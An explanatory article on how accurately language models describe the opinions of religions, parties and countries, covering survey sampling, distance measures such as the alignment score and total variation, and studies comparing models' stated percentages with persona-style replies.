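# How faithfully language models speak for religions, cultures, parties and other named groups

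## What does it mean for a language model to speak for a group?

Language models are the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They often describe what other people think, such as where Republicans stand on immigration, how Catholics regard divorce, or what Japanese parents expect of a school. An attribution is any statement by a model that assigns a belief, value or position to a named group. Researchers check attributions against opinion surveys, official documents and what the groups' members say, so the subject draws on polling and political science about as much as on computer science.

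### One question, three kinds of answer

Americans disagree about whether a person convicted of murder should face the death penalty. A model can attribute a view on this question to Democrats in at least three ways.

One way for a model to speak for a group is to answer as a member, such as a Democrat. A user writes a persona prompt, which tells the model to reply as a member of a given group, and the model returns something like "I'm against it. The courts get too many of these cases wrong." The reply doesn't mention Democrats, so only the prompt attributes the view to them. The attribution is weak because real Democrats hold both views, and a single imagined Democrat could plausibly hold either. The replies become a claim about the group once someone collects many of them and counts them. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, call this procedure emulation.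 They generated 100 free-text replies to each survey question and had another model sort each reply under one of the survey's answer options.

The user can also ask for numbers instead of role-play. In estimation, the model states what percentage of Democrats would give each answer to a survey question, say 40 percent in favour and 60 percent opposed. These percentages are a response distribution, the share of a group that chooses each answer. Anyone with survey results for Democrats can check the model's estimate after a single reply.

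People often get attributed-viewpoint answers without having asked about any group. Someone asks a chatbot whether the death penalty is right, and the chatbot lists the positions and who holds them: many Democrats oppose it because courts make mistakes, most Republicans see it as a just punishment for murder, and the Catholic Church rejects it. "Many" is hard to check, because it is true if 48 percent of Democrats oppose the death penalty and arguably still true if 20 percent do. Some answers omit even that word and say "Democrats oppose it", which is a generic statement, a sentence about a group with no quantity in it.

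*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a review of work on how models should handle human disagreement, separates three goals that roughly correspond to these forms. A model can stay faithful to one stated perspective, match the shares in which a population holds each view, or cover the range of views. An attributed-viewpoint answer aims for coverage but also names who holds each view, so it could include every serious position on the death penalty and still attribute one to the wrong people.

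### Whose view counts as the group's view

"What Democrats think" can mean the party's official position, the views of the people who speak for it, or the opinions of its members. One has to know which of these an attribution is about to say that it is wrong.

These differ on the death penalty. In 2016 the Democrats became the first major American party to call for an end to capital punishment in a platform, the statement of policy that a party adopts at its convention (Scanlon 2024, *Democrats omit call to abolish the federal death penalty*). The 2020 platform repeated the call: "Democrats continue to support abolishing the death penalty." The 2024 platform was the first since 2004 to leave the subject out, according to HuffPost's *Democrats Scrub Death Penalty Opposition From Campaign Platform* (2024), even though the nominee, Kamala Harris, had opposed the death penalty in earlier offices.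 Elected Democrats still campaign against it. John Bucy III, a Democratic state representative, filed a bill in November 2026 to abolish it in Texas (Radcliffe and Miller 2026, *Future of the Texas death penalty under Democratic Governor Gina Hinojosa*).

Ordinary Democrats are almost evenly split on the death penalty. In a July 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 51 percent of them favoured it for murder and 48 percent opposed it (Oliphant and Cerda, 2026, *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder*). So the sentence "Democrats oppose the death penalty" accurately describes the 2020 platform and Representative Bucy, but nothing in the 2024 platform supports it, and it is not true of most Democrats surveyed. A reader who sees the sentence in a chatbot's answer can't tell which of these it is meant to describe.

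Most American Catholics disagree with both the pope and official Church teaching on the death penalty. The Vatican's *New revision of number 2267 of the Catechism of the Catholic Church* (2018) changed the official summary of Catholic doctrine to call the death penalty "inadmissible", and Pope Leo XIV condemned capital punishment again in April 2026. Yet in Pew's July survey, 65 percent of American Catholics favoured it and 34 percent opposed it, according to Catholic World Report. The revised text also acknowledges that the Church long considered execution an appropriate response to some crimes, so a model could describe the older teaching correctly and still mislead someone who wants to know the present one.

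Many groups have no official position to consult. Conservatives have no official creed, and a national culture has no platform and nobody with a clear right to speak for it. For such groups, the members' opinions are usually the best reference, but somebody still has to decide who counts as a member. Pew, for example, counts independents as Democrats if they say, when asked, that they lean towards the party. In its 2026 figures, 28 percent of adults called themselves Democrats and another 20 percent leaned that way, so about four in ten of the people behind the 51 percent figure did not at first call themselves Democrats.

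The group may also contain smaller groups that disagree with each other. Among liberal Democrats, 62 percent opposed the death penalty, while 62 percent of conservative and moderate Democrats favoured it. Democrats also differed by education, with 60 percent of those with a high school education or less in favour, against 36 percent of those with a postgraduate degree. A model can therefore give an accurate figure for all Democrats and still be wrong about any of these subgroups. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate this with a hypothetical population of two equally large groups, in which 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups still reports the correct 50 percent for the whole population, but it is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

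### How a survey arrives at a figure for a subgroup

Pew's figure for Democrats comes from a survey of American adults in general. Pew recruits a standing panel by writing to a random sample of home addresses and inviting the adult with the next birthday. In July 2026 it sampled 4,173 panel members, and 3,554 answered. Some kinds of people join panels and answer surveys more readily than others, so Pew weights the respondents, counting some as more than one person and others as less, until the sample resembles the country in age, education, race, religion, party and past voting. The figure for Democrats is the weighted share among the 1,911 respondents who identified with the party or leaned towards it.

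A different random 1,911 would have given a slightly different answer. Pollsters express this sampling error as a margin on either side of the reported share. For a simple random sample of n people, in which a share p gives some answer, the usual margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

and about 95 of every 100 samples will produce a range that contains the true share. With 1,911 people and a share near one half, the formula gives 2.2 percentage points. Pew reports 2.7, because unequal weights cost some precision. Support among all Democrats could then easily be anywhere from 48 to 54 percent, and the survey can't say which side has the majority. It follows that a model which estimates 49 percent and a model which estimates 53 percent are both consistent with the evidence, and nobody can rank them on this question alone.

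The margin of error grows as the group shrinks. A group with a quarter as many respondents has twice the margin, and for a group of 100 respondents it is about ten points even before weighting. This soon becomes a problem for religious minorities and for groups defined by a combination of traits. Oliphant and Cerda show no separate figure for Black Republicans because they make up too small a share of the population. Catholics are numerous enough to be much easier to study. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2026) is based on 1,848 Catholics in a sample of 9,750 adults, with a margin of 3.2 points.

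Polls are also uncertain in ways that the formula for sampling error doesn't capture. Between September 2019 and August 2020, Pew asked about the death penalty by telephone and online at nearly the same times, and the telephone surveys found support 9 to 13 points lower. CNA's *Poll* (2025), from a Catholic news service, reports a November 2025 poll of 1,000 Catholic voters in which 55 percent supported the death penalty, 20 percent opposed it and 25 percent were unsure. Pew's results have no "unsure" category, and Pew surveyed Catholic adults, not just voters. Any figure for what Catholics think depends on which Catholics were asked and what the question was, so a model's claim about their views can look better or worse depending on which poll the checker uses.

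### Where a model's statements about groups come from

A language model answers as a Democrat the same way it produces any other text, by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. For each possible token, it computes p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), the probability of token number n given all the tokens before it. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat". The program picks one of the probable tokens, adds it to the text and recalculates until the reply is complete. Because the choice involves chance, the same prompt can yield different replies, so researchers can collect answers from a hundred simulated Democrats using one model.

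The probabilities come from training. In the first phase, pre-training, the developer feeds the model huge amounts of books, news articles, code and online discussion, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts what comes next more accurately. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that predicting the next comment in an online argument requires some model of the people arguing. After a commenter writes "as a lifelong Democrat", some continuations become more likely. The model learned those probabilities from text written by Democrats, but also by their opponents, journalists and pollsters.

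A base model's probabilities are estimates of what text comes next, so they can't be read directly as the share of a group that holds an opinion. If a model gives a 60 percent chance that a self-described Democrat's next words oppose the death penalty, that figure would match the share of Democrats who oppose it only if the Democrats who write about the death penalty, and the things they write, were representative of the whole group. There is no reason to assume that they are.

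Chatbots run on post-trained models. After pre-training a model, developers train it further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, and adjust it to make replies they judge helpful and accurate more likely. Marks and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, suggest thinking of the result as a character, "the Assistant", that the model has learned to write, though they are unsure how complete this account is. Building on this idea, Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model prompted to speak as a Democrat may be producing the Assistant's impression of one, whereas a base model continues the Democrat's text directly.

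Base and post-trained models also need different prompts. Grief-Albert and colleagues had a base model answer as a Democrat by writing the opening of an interview in which the participant has already said "I am a Democrat", adding the survey question, and letting the model complete the reply. To have it estimate the distribution of answers, they gave it a sentence that introduces the distribution and stops where the first percentage belongs. A post-trained model can follow instructions, so the researchers told it to answer as a person with a given attribute, or to return whole-number percentages that add up to 100.

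### Where people meet these attributions

Research on simulated survey respondents goes back largely to Argyle and colleagues, whose paper appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in *Political Analysis* in 2023. They wrote a short first-person backstory for each of thousands of real participants in American surveys, with details such as ideology, party, race, sex, income and age. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, then continued the text by answering as that person.

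The real participants solved a particular problem. People who write on the internet are not a representative sample of voters, so a model left to itself will produce the wrong mixture of people. If V is a vote and B a backstory, the overall result is

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

summed over all the backstories. Argyle and colleagues took the mixture, P(B), from a nationally representative survey and only the answers, P(V | B), from the model. They named the method silicon sampling. It corrects the mixture and does nothing for the answers: if the model has conservative Black women wrong, putting the right number of them in the sample won't help. The method therefore depends on what the paper calls algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which the links between backgrounds and attitudes in a model mirror those among real people. The authors did not claim that it could reproduce a specific individual.

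Simulated respondents have since become a commercial product. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026), researchers and firms use them to estimate public opinion, study markets and test questionnaires before giving them to real people. They appeal because they provide answers within minutes, at a fraction of the cost of fieldwork, even for hard-to-reach populations. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* objects to using models in place of people, and argues for treating them as simulation tools whose output needs checking against human data. It lists "essentializing identities" among the errors to avoid, which roughly means assuming that a group label determines what the members are like.

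A market researcher who buys simulated answers at least knows that they are simulated. Someone who asks a chatbot about abortion, gun control or assisted dying mostly wants help with the question, but the answer also includes claims about who believes what. Chatbots often attribute viewpoints to groups in these answers, partly because developers tell them to present several sides of contested issues.

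Summaries of public debate also attribute views to groups. A city might ask residents whether to expand its car-free streets, receive two thousand comments, and have a model condense them into a page on which "residents" want one thing and "shop owners" another. The comments come only from people who chose to write, but the summary can easily present their views as those of the whole group. This could happen with the readers' comments beneath Catholic World Report's article on the Pew survey, where dozens of people argue, many over whether the 2018 teaching binds Catholics at all, and most seem to defend capital punishment. A model asked to summarise the thread might well write that Catholics favour the death penalty. That would match Pew's figure for American Catholics, but only by luck, since the thread contains the views of a few dozen readers of one website.

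## How can the faithfulness of an attribution be measured?

To check an attribution against a survey, researchers compare the group's response distribution with the model's and usually summarize the comparison as a single number. Two such measures are common, and they can give very different results for the same model. A model can also score well on both even if it has learned very little about the group.

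### The alignment score and total variation distance

Most opinion questions offer their answers in order, for instance from "a great deal" down to "not at all". If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to the truth than one that answers "not at all". *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) accounts for this by using the Wasserstein distance to compare a model's answers with a group's. If the options are numbered in order, this distance is the smallest average number of places the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the group's distribution of answers.

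The calculation uses running totals. Let F_H(k) be the share of the human group that chose option k or an earlier one, and F_M(k) the same share for the model. With N options,

W = Σ |F_M(k) − F_H(k)|, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

W can't be larger than N − 1, which happens when the whole group stands at one end of the scale and the whole model crowd at the other. Dividing by N − 1 therefore puts every question on the same footing, and subtracting from 1 makes high numbers good:

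alignment score = the average over all questions of 1 − W / (N − 1)

A score of 1 is a perfect match.

Total variation distance ignores the order of the options. It is the share of answers that would have to move to another option, near or far, for the two distributions to match. If H(i) and M(i) are the shares of the group and the model that choose option i,

TV = ½ × Σ |M(i) − H(i)|

The sum is halved because it counts each answer that moves twice, once at the option it leaves and once at the option it joins. A distance of 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible result. In the example where the whole group says "a great deal", both models have a total variation distance of 1, while their alignment scores on a four-option scale are 0.67 and 0. The Wasserstein distance makes no sense for questions whose options have no order, such as which party someone would vote for. In *Beyond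 Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) use the Wasserstein distance for ordered questions and total variation for the rest.

### A worked example

Suppose a survey asks a group about the death penalty, with four possible answers. The figures below are invented.

| | Strongly favour | Somewhat favour | Somewhat oppose | Strongly oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
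| Model | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Uniform guess | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

If the options are scored from 1 to 4, the group's and the model's mean answers are both 2.0, so comparing only the means would show no error.

For the alignment score, the group's running totals are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90, and the model's are 0.10, 0.90 and 1.00. The gaps are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, which add up to 0.60. Dividing by 3 gives 0.20, and subtracting that from 1 gives an alignment score of 0.80. For total variation, the gaps between the two rows of the table are 0.30, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.10. They add up to 1.00, and the total variation is half of that, 0.50.

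So half of the model's answers are on the wrong option, but the alignment score is still 0.80 because most of them are only one place away from where they should be. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, note that the Wasserstein distance divided by N − 1 never exceeds the total variation distance. Alignment scores therefore tend to give a more favourable picture than total variation does for the same answers.

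The last row of the table is a guess that someone who knew nothing about the group might make. Its running totals are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, which differ from the group's by 0.15, 0.20 and 0.15, so its alignment score is 0.83. Its total variation distance is half of 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.15, or 0.20. The uninformed guess scores better than the model on both measures.

But it may not be the better description. In the group, 70 percent favour the death penalty. The model's figure is 90 percent and the guess is 50, so both are off by 20 points, in opposite directions. The model makes the group look more united than it is, while the guess shows no majority. The model is more useful to someone who only wants to know which side most members take. Neither measure shows the direction of an error. The alignment score also treats a move from "somewhat favour" to "somewhat oppose", where a person changes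 sides, as no bigger than a move from "strongly favour" to "somewhat favour".

### Why divided groups are easy to match

The uniform guess did well because the group's opinions are fairly spread out. When a group splits evenly over four options, even the worst possible answer, which puts everybody at one end, gets an alignment score of 0.50, compared with 0 for the worst answer when all members choose the first option. A model that spreads its percentages across the options will therefore look well informed about any divided group.

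Liu and colleagues found a striking case in the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their beliefs and values. They had an openly available model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, state percentages for the survey's questions without naming any country, and then compared this one set of percentages with the answers of 66 countries and regions. Mongolia came second, ahead of every English-speaking country except the United States. The model had seen almost no Mongolian text in training. Scores for a uniform guess help to explain the result:

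| Alignment score with | Mongolia | United States | Myanmar |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 0.888 | 0.892 | 0.767 |
| Uniform guess | 0.863 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Difference | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.017 |

Mongolians' answers are close to evenly spread, so a blank guess already scores 0.863 there. The model improves on that guess by 0.092 for the United States but by only 0.025 for Mongolia, though the two final scores are nearly the same. Mongolia ranked second for this model but between 8th and 26th for five others. Liu and colleagues don't rule out that the model's answers resemble Mongolian opinion, but the score alone is not evidence that those answers draw on any information about Mongolia.

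One remedy is to report what an uninformed guess would have scored. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) makes the general point that without a baseline nobody can say whether a given distance is large. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, build the baseline into the score:

S = 100 × (1 − TV between model and group / TV between uniform guess and group)

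A perfect match scores 100, a model no better than the uniform guess scores 0, and the model in the worked example would score 100 × (1 − 0.50/0.20) = −150. In practice, the divisor is the average for a whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when a group is exactly evenly split. The best of the 45 models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 across 20 datasets of human answers. Ten models scored below zero, so they did worse than the uniform guess, which would be hard to tell from a list of alignment scores around 0.8.

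It also helps to compare a model's score with what a perfectly informed model could achieve. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, drew 30 random answers to each question from the true distribution and compared them with that distribution. The average total variation distance was 0.115, from chance alone, compared with 0.363 for a uniform guess. Sampling error in the survey has the same effect. If only 30 people from a group responded, a model that gives the group's true distribution will appear wrong by about 0.115. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) raises this problem for World Values Survey groups, some of which have 15 respondents and others 350.

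A model's score depends at least as much on how researchers obtain its percentages. In Meister and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 had an average distance of 0.229 when it stated the percentages. When they used the probabilities it gave to each answer letter instead, the distance was 0.550, far worse than a uniform guess. *QSTN* (2025) compares eight ways of getting survey answers from ten models and also finds significant differences between the methods.

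### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Much of the research on attributions uses one of two collections of survey questions. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 polls of the Pew Research Center's standing panel of American adults. OpinionQA has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects from guns to personal relationships, and it gives the weighted distribution of answers for the whole sample and for 60 groups defined by traits such as party, religion, income and age.

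The researchers gave the model each question with its options lettered A, B, C and so on, and recorded the probability that the model gave to each letter as the next token. They left out the option to refuse, rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and took the result as the model's response distribution. Without further context, this distribution shows the model's default answers. To make the model speak for a group, they added an earlier survey answer that revealed membership, a short self-description, or an instruction to pretend to be a member.

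A model's OpinionQA score is easier to interpret when compared with how well human groups match each other. Santurkar and colleagues found that the default answers of most of the nine models they tested matched the American public about as well as Democrats match Republicans on climate change. Each of the 60 human groups was closer to the general public than any of the models.

They describe their work as a probe and warn developers against simply maximising the score. No model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion by default, and nobody should want a model that matches racist views. The warning has less force when a prompt names the group and asks what its members think, because a closer match is then a more accurate description.

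Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the approach to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares two distributions without considering the order of the answer options. This score and the alignment score both run from 0 to 1, but a 0.7 on one isn't comparable to a 0.7 on the other. Some newer studies report several measures together. *Mind the Gap* (2026), on public opinion in Asia, reports the alignment score and two distances that ignore order.

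Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, uses survey questions written for people, so it is uncertain what a model's answers measure, and that its national figures do not show disagreement within a country. Coverage is also uneven. Liu and colleagues selected 100 of the questions and found that a few countries had answers to fewer than five of them, so a country's place in a ranking can depend on which questions its people were asked.

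### The order and labels of the options

A person who strongly favours the death penalty will usually say so whether that answer comes first or last. Language models are less reliable. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks about matters such as sex, income and health insurance. They repeated each question with the answers in different orders, while the letters stayed in alphabetical order. A model that responds only to the content should then pick the letter A in 1/k of cases, where k is the number of options. The researchers defined

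A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

and found a substantial bias in all the models, strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. On the question about sex, simply reversing the two answers could make GPT-2 appear to represent a population with far too many women instead of far too many men. In an opinion survey where "strongly agree" is option A, the same habit would look like conviction.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed this bias by averaging over all the orders. Base models' averaged responses were almost uniform on every question. Post-trained models varied more, but even GPT-4, which came closest to the census, was nearer to the census than to a uniform guess on only 6 of the 25 questions.

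This puts some earlier findings in doubt. If a model's answers are nearly uniform, the groups it seems to represent best will be the ones whose members are most evenly divided, as with Mongolia. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the survey data behind both OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Santurkar and colleagues reported that base models' default answers were closest to those of lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans, and suggested that the models imitate similar pools of internet writers. These groups' answers are also the closest to uniform in the income, ideology and religion categories. OpenAI's base model ada scored 0.822 with moderates, 0.811 with very conservative people and 0.791 with very liberal people, and a slight difference in how evenly each group splits could account for gaps this small.

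These were default answers from models released in 2024 or earlier, and newer models may be steadier. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of whether models give in to users, repeated each question 33 times, sometimes with the options reversed. Listing a verdict first made a model only about 2 percentage points more likely to choose it, and in 83 percent of cases the answer never changed. On some follow-up questions, however, the order shifted answers by as much as 23 points, mostly in GPT-5 mini. These weren't survey questions, so the size of the effect in opinion research today remains uncertain.

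The standard precaution against bias from the order of the options is to ask every question several times with the options rearranged and average the results. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, concludes that this is the only workable correction when researchers can see only a model's text. Telling the model that the order is random doesn't remove the bias, and neither does asking it to reason first. Shuffling a scale that runs from strong agreement to strong disagreement produces an odd question, but researchers can at least present the scale in both directions.

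### Spread, differences between groups, and links between questions

Three further checks can detect when a model with a decent average score still describes groups in ways that pollsters would reject.

The simplest check is to compare the spread of the model's answers with the spread of the group's. In the worked example, with options counted from 1 to 4, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 1.0 for the group, 0.2 for the model and 1.25 for the uniform guess. The model's variance is a fifth of the group's, which is a case of flattening, or showing less disagreement inside a group than there is. The variance makes this much clearer than the alignment score of 0.80 does. Williams and colleagues ran this check on a small model, Phi-3, using World Values Survey questions and ten groups such as Germans, women and conservatives. Persona prompts reduced the spread of its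 answers, often to a single stereotyped reply. A version of the model that its developers had fine-tuned on Reddit posts by members of each group often showed more disagreement than the survey did.

Another check looks at the differences between groups. da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, give the example of three imaginary models that describe three groups. One gives every group the same opinions, another pushes the groups too far apart, and the last has the right amount of difference but assigns it to the wrong groups. All three reproduce the overall population exactly, and their average accuracy for the separate groups is nearly identical. To tell them apart, da Silva and colleagues calculate the distance between every pair of groups, once from the survey and once from the model. The ratio

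A = median distance between groups in the model / median distance between groups in the survey

is below 1 if the model plays differences down and above 1 if it exaggerates them. They then rank the pairs from most alike to least alike in each source and correlate the two rankings. A correlation near 1 means that the model has the right groups close together and the right groups far apart.

They applied these measures to answers on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and social trust from several hundred narrowly defined groups in five countries, such as people of the same country, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. Across 164 combinations of model, question and method, the median accuracy (the alignment score averaged over the groups) was 0.83, and the median correlation was 0.06. A baseline that gave every group the same average answer was at least as accurate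 as the model in 157 of the 164 cases. Such narrow groups have few respondents, so survey noise may account for part of the low correlation, but it can't explain why ignoring people's background works just as well. The models' answers usually did vary with the background in the prompt, but the variation seldom matched the real differences between groups. Of the nine cases where an unmodified model exaggerated those differences, only one had a correlation above 0.1.

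Developers sometimes fine-tune a model on a country's survey answers to make it more faithful to that country, but the same study shows that this can look successful on the wrong measure. When da Silva and colleagues did this for Mexico, the models' average answers moved 0.038 closer to the Mexican average, but a combined score for accuracy, amount of difference and pattern of difference fell slightly, by 0.010.

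The remaining check compares how answers to different questions are related. In human surveys, groups that attach great importance to family may also value respect for authority, and social scientists rely on such links to describe whole outlooks. A model that answers some questions accurately and others inaccurately could lose these links. Williams and colleagues calculated each group's mean answer to about 175 ordered questions, correlated every pair of questions across the ten groups, and did the same with the model's answers. They then correlated the two sets of results. Persona prompts reached 0.158 and the fine-tuned version 0.090, even though the fine-tuned version was better at matching single questions. Survey noise can't explain these low scores, because the same comparison between two random halves of the human respondents gave 0.999.

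That result comes from one small model, and the method detects only links between groups. Testing for links among one person's opinions would require the model to fill in a whole questionnaire as one consistent respondent. Still, a model that describes a group well on each question may be giving it a combination of views that nobody holds.

### What survey scores leave out

All of these measures need answers that fit survey options. When a chatbot writes that many Democrats oppose the death penalty because courts make mistakes, researchers can at best use a survey to test the claim about opposition. The reason is a separate claim, which a response distribution doesn't capture. Researchers can sort free text into answer options, but doing so discards the reasons and the tone. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether a model's multiple-choice opinions carry over to its ordinary writing,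 and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite evidence that the two may not match.

A model could estimate American Catholics' views on the death penalty exactly and still misstate the Catechism, so claims about official teaching have to be checked against the official documents, including their dates.

Members of a group might also accept every percentage in a description and still not recognise themselves in it, and only they can judge that. Wu and Bodhwani argue that an answer meant to cover the range of views needs evidence that real people hold or endorse the views it lists. Of the 70 works they reviewed up to October 2026, four tested this for a general population. They found none that met their criteria for a country or a group within one.

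## Do models know what groups think, and does it show when they speak as a member?

A model can show what it has learned about Democrats' views on the death penalty by estimating the percentage who hold each view or by answering as individual Democrats. In post-trained models, the two methods usually give different results, and the estimated percentages are closer to what the group actually thinks.

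### Stating a percentage and acting it out

Meister and colleagues isolated the problem with a task that requires no knowledge of people. They told a model how often a biased coin lands heads and asked it to simulate one flip. A faithful simulator would give the token "H" that probability. The model's token probabilities were far off, even though the prompt contained the right number. The results were much closer when the model stated the probability instead, or wrote a string of 30 flips. So a model can have the right figure and still not produce answers in that proportion.

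With real survey questions, even writing out a string of answers was less accurate than stating percentages. When Anthropic's Opus model wrote 30 answers on a group's behalf, it ended up 44 percent further from the survey than when it stated percentages. The difference was 21 percent for GPT-4 and 9 percent for GPT-3.5. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Meister and colleagues also asked crowd workers to guess the percentages for American groups. Their guesses had an average total variation distance of 0.250 from the survey, against 0.204 for GPT-4. People tend to misjudge what the other party thinks, however, so they are easy to outperform on this task.

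Grief-Albert and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models and added base models. They used 59 economic questions from a September 2019 Pew survey, each with four possible answers. The models answered for seven populations: the American public, Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and upper-income people. They tested three openly available models in both base and post-trained form, so only the further training differs within each pair. The table shows the average total variation distance from the survey. Lower is better, and a uniform guess scores 0.271.

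| | Base model, estimation | Post-trained model, estimation | Base model, emulation | Post-trained model, emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| Olmo-3, 7B | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| Olmo-3, 32B | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.274 | 0.427 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 0.142 | not tested | not tested |

In the last column, post-trained models speaking as members did much worse than a uniform guess, which requires no knowledge of the group. Chance error from sampling a hundred replies is probably only about 0.06, too little to explain figures around 0.4. The base models' replies were about as far from the survey as the uniform guess by this measure, and beat it in 11 of 21 comparisons. They beat it in 20 of 21 by the Wasserstein distance, which treats answers near the right option as smaller errors.

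The post-trained model estimated better in two of the three pairs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall. How much it improved on a uniform guess depended heavily on the group. It reduced the error by about two thirds for very liberal people (a distance of 0.119, versus 0.343 for the uniform guess), but by about a quarter for very conservative people (0.174 versus 0.235).

Grief-Albert and colleagues also compared the six narrower groups with each other. The distances between groups were about 70 percent of their real size in the base models' replies and about twice their real size in the post-trained models' replies. The base models were also better at keeping similar groups close together and different groups far apart, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained models. None of these correlations is very precise, because there were only 15 pairs of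 groups, most of them involving party or ideology.

The post-trained models thus flattened differences within groups and exaggerated differences between them. Both errors occur if nearly every simulated Democrat gives one answer and nearly every simulated Republican gives another. The models' replies within a group shared 8 to 14 times as many two-word sequences as the base models' replies did.

The exact numbers are not fully reliable. The sorting model's labels matched a human annotator's on 74 percent of a sample, and it could not use between 13 and 21 percent of the base models' replies. The survey is also older than much of the text the models were trained on. Nobody outside the leading companies can check whether the pattern holds for their largest models, because the companies don't release the base versions.

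### Why the replies are too much alike

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that the sameness may come from the Assistant, the character that a post-trained model has learned to write. A helpful assistant answers a factual question about percentages using whatever information is available, so estimation works well. But when the model replies a hundred times as a Democrat, the same Assistant is playing the Democrat each time, which isn't the case with a base model.

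A simpler explanation is that post-training makes all of a model's writing less varied, whatever the character. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers would have to find the stage of training at which the variety disappears and check whether replies for different groups pass through the same internal representations. Grief-Albert and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right.

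*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the simpler explanation. The study compared versions of small open models on OpinionQA. In six of eight comparisons, the version whose answers changed more with the persona matched the survey worse, and the more responsive version was always a post-trained one. The study then adjusted each version's temperature, a setting that makes its probabilities more even or more concentrated without changing their order. A single adjustment, fitted to human answers, removed almost all of the disadvantage, as we would expect if post-training had mainly made the models overconfident.

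But these were multiple-choice answers, and what worked for them may not work for free text. Grief-Albert and colleagues had already raised the post-trained models' temperature to 1.5 for free-text replies, and the replies stayed alike.

Changing the temperature also can't correct a model that is wrong about which group is more likely to give an answer. Zhou and colleagues checked how often models got the direction of a difference between two groups right, such as whether older or younger people were more likely to say yes. The models were right 57 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Two halves of the human sample agreed with each other 95 percent of the time. Base models did about as badly, so post-training can't be the cause.

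More recent models' answers still vary too little. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models predict how individual people play economic games and fill in personality questionnaires, then compared the spread of the predictions with the spread of the real answers. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, reproduced 53 percent of the human standard deviation, GPT 5.6 Sol 63 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 70 percent. Centaur-70B, which its developers had fine-tuned on psychology experiments, reached 93 percent. The benchmark did not test what named groups believe. Some loss of spread is also natural, because the best guess about a person one knows little about is usually close to average.

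### When the stated percentages and the chosen answer disagree

Liu and colleagues asked more narrowly whether a model that states percentages for a group would also choose the answer it ranked highest. They had three open models respond to World Values Survey questions as a typical respondent from each country. Each model stated a percentage for every option and, in a separate reply, answered with a single letter. For the single-letter reply, the researchers recorded the probability of each possible letter. On 37 percent of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage was not the letter the model was most likely to give.

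The letters and the stated percentages were about equally good at identifying a country's most common answer. Liu and colleagues compared each method's top answer with the country's, giving partial credit for near misses, and the letters scored 0.75 to 0.81 and the stated percentages 0.77 to 0.81. The methods differed more in how well they showed disagreement. On a scale from 0, where everyone chooses one option, to 1, where the options are equally popular, the countries' real answers averaged 0.77. The stated percentages were slightly too even, at 0.83 to 0.87, and the letter probabilities were far too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51. A single reply in a member's voice may therefore be as good a guess at the group's most common answer as the stated percentages are, but it doesn't show how many members disagree.

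Liu and colleagues propose mixing the two. If L stands for the letter probabilities and S for the stated percentages, the mixture is

D = w × L + (1 − w) × S

with a weight w between 0 and 1. They choose w so that D stays as close as possible to S, with a penalty whenever the top option in D differs from the top option in L.

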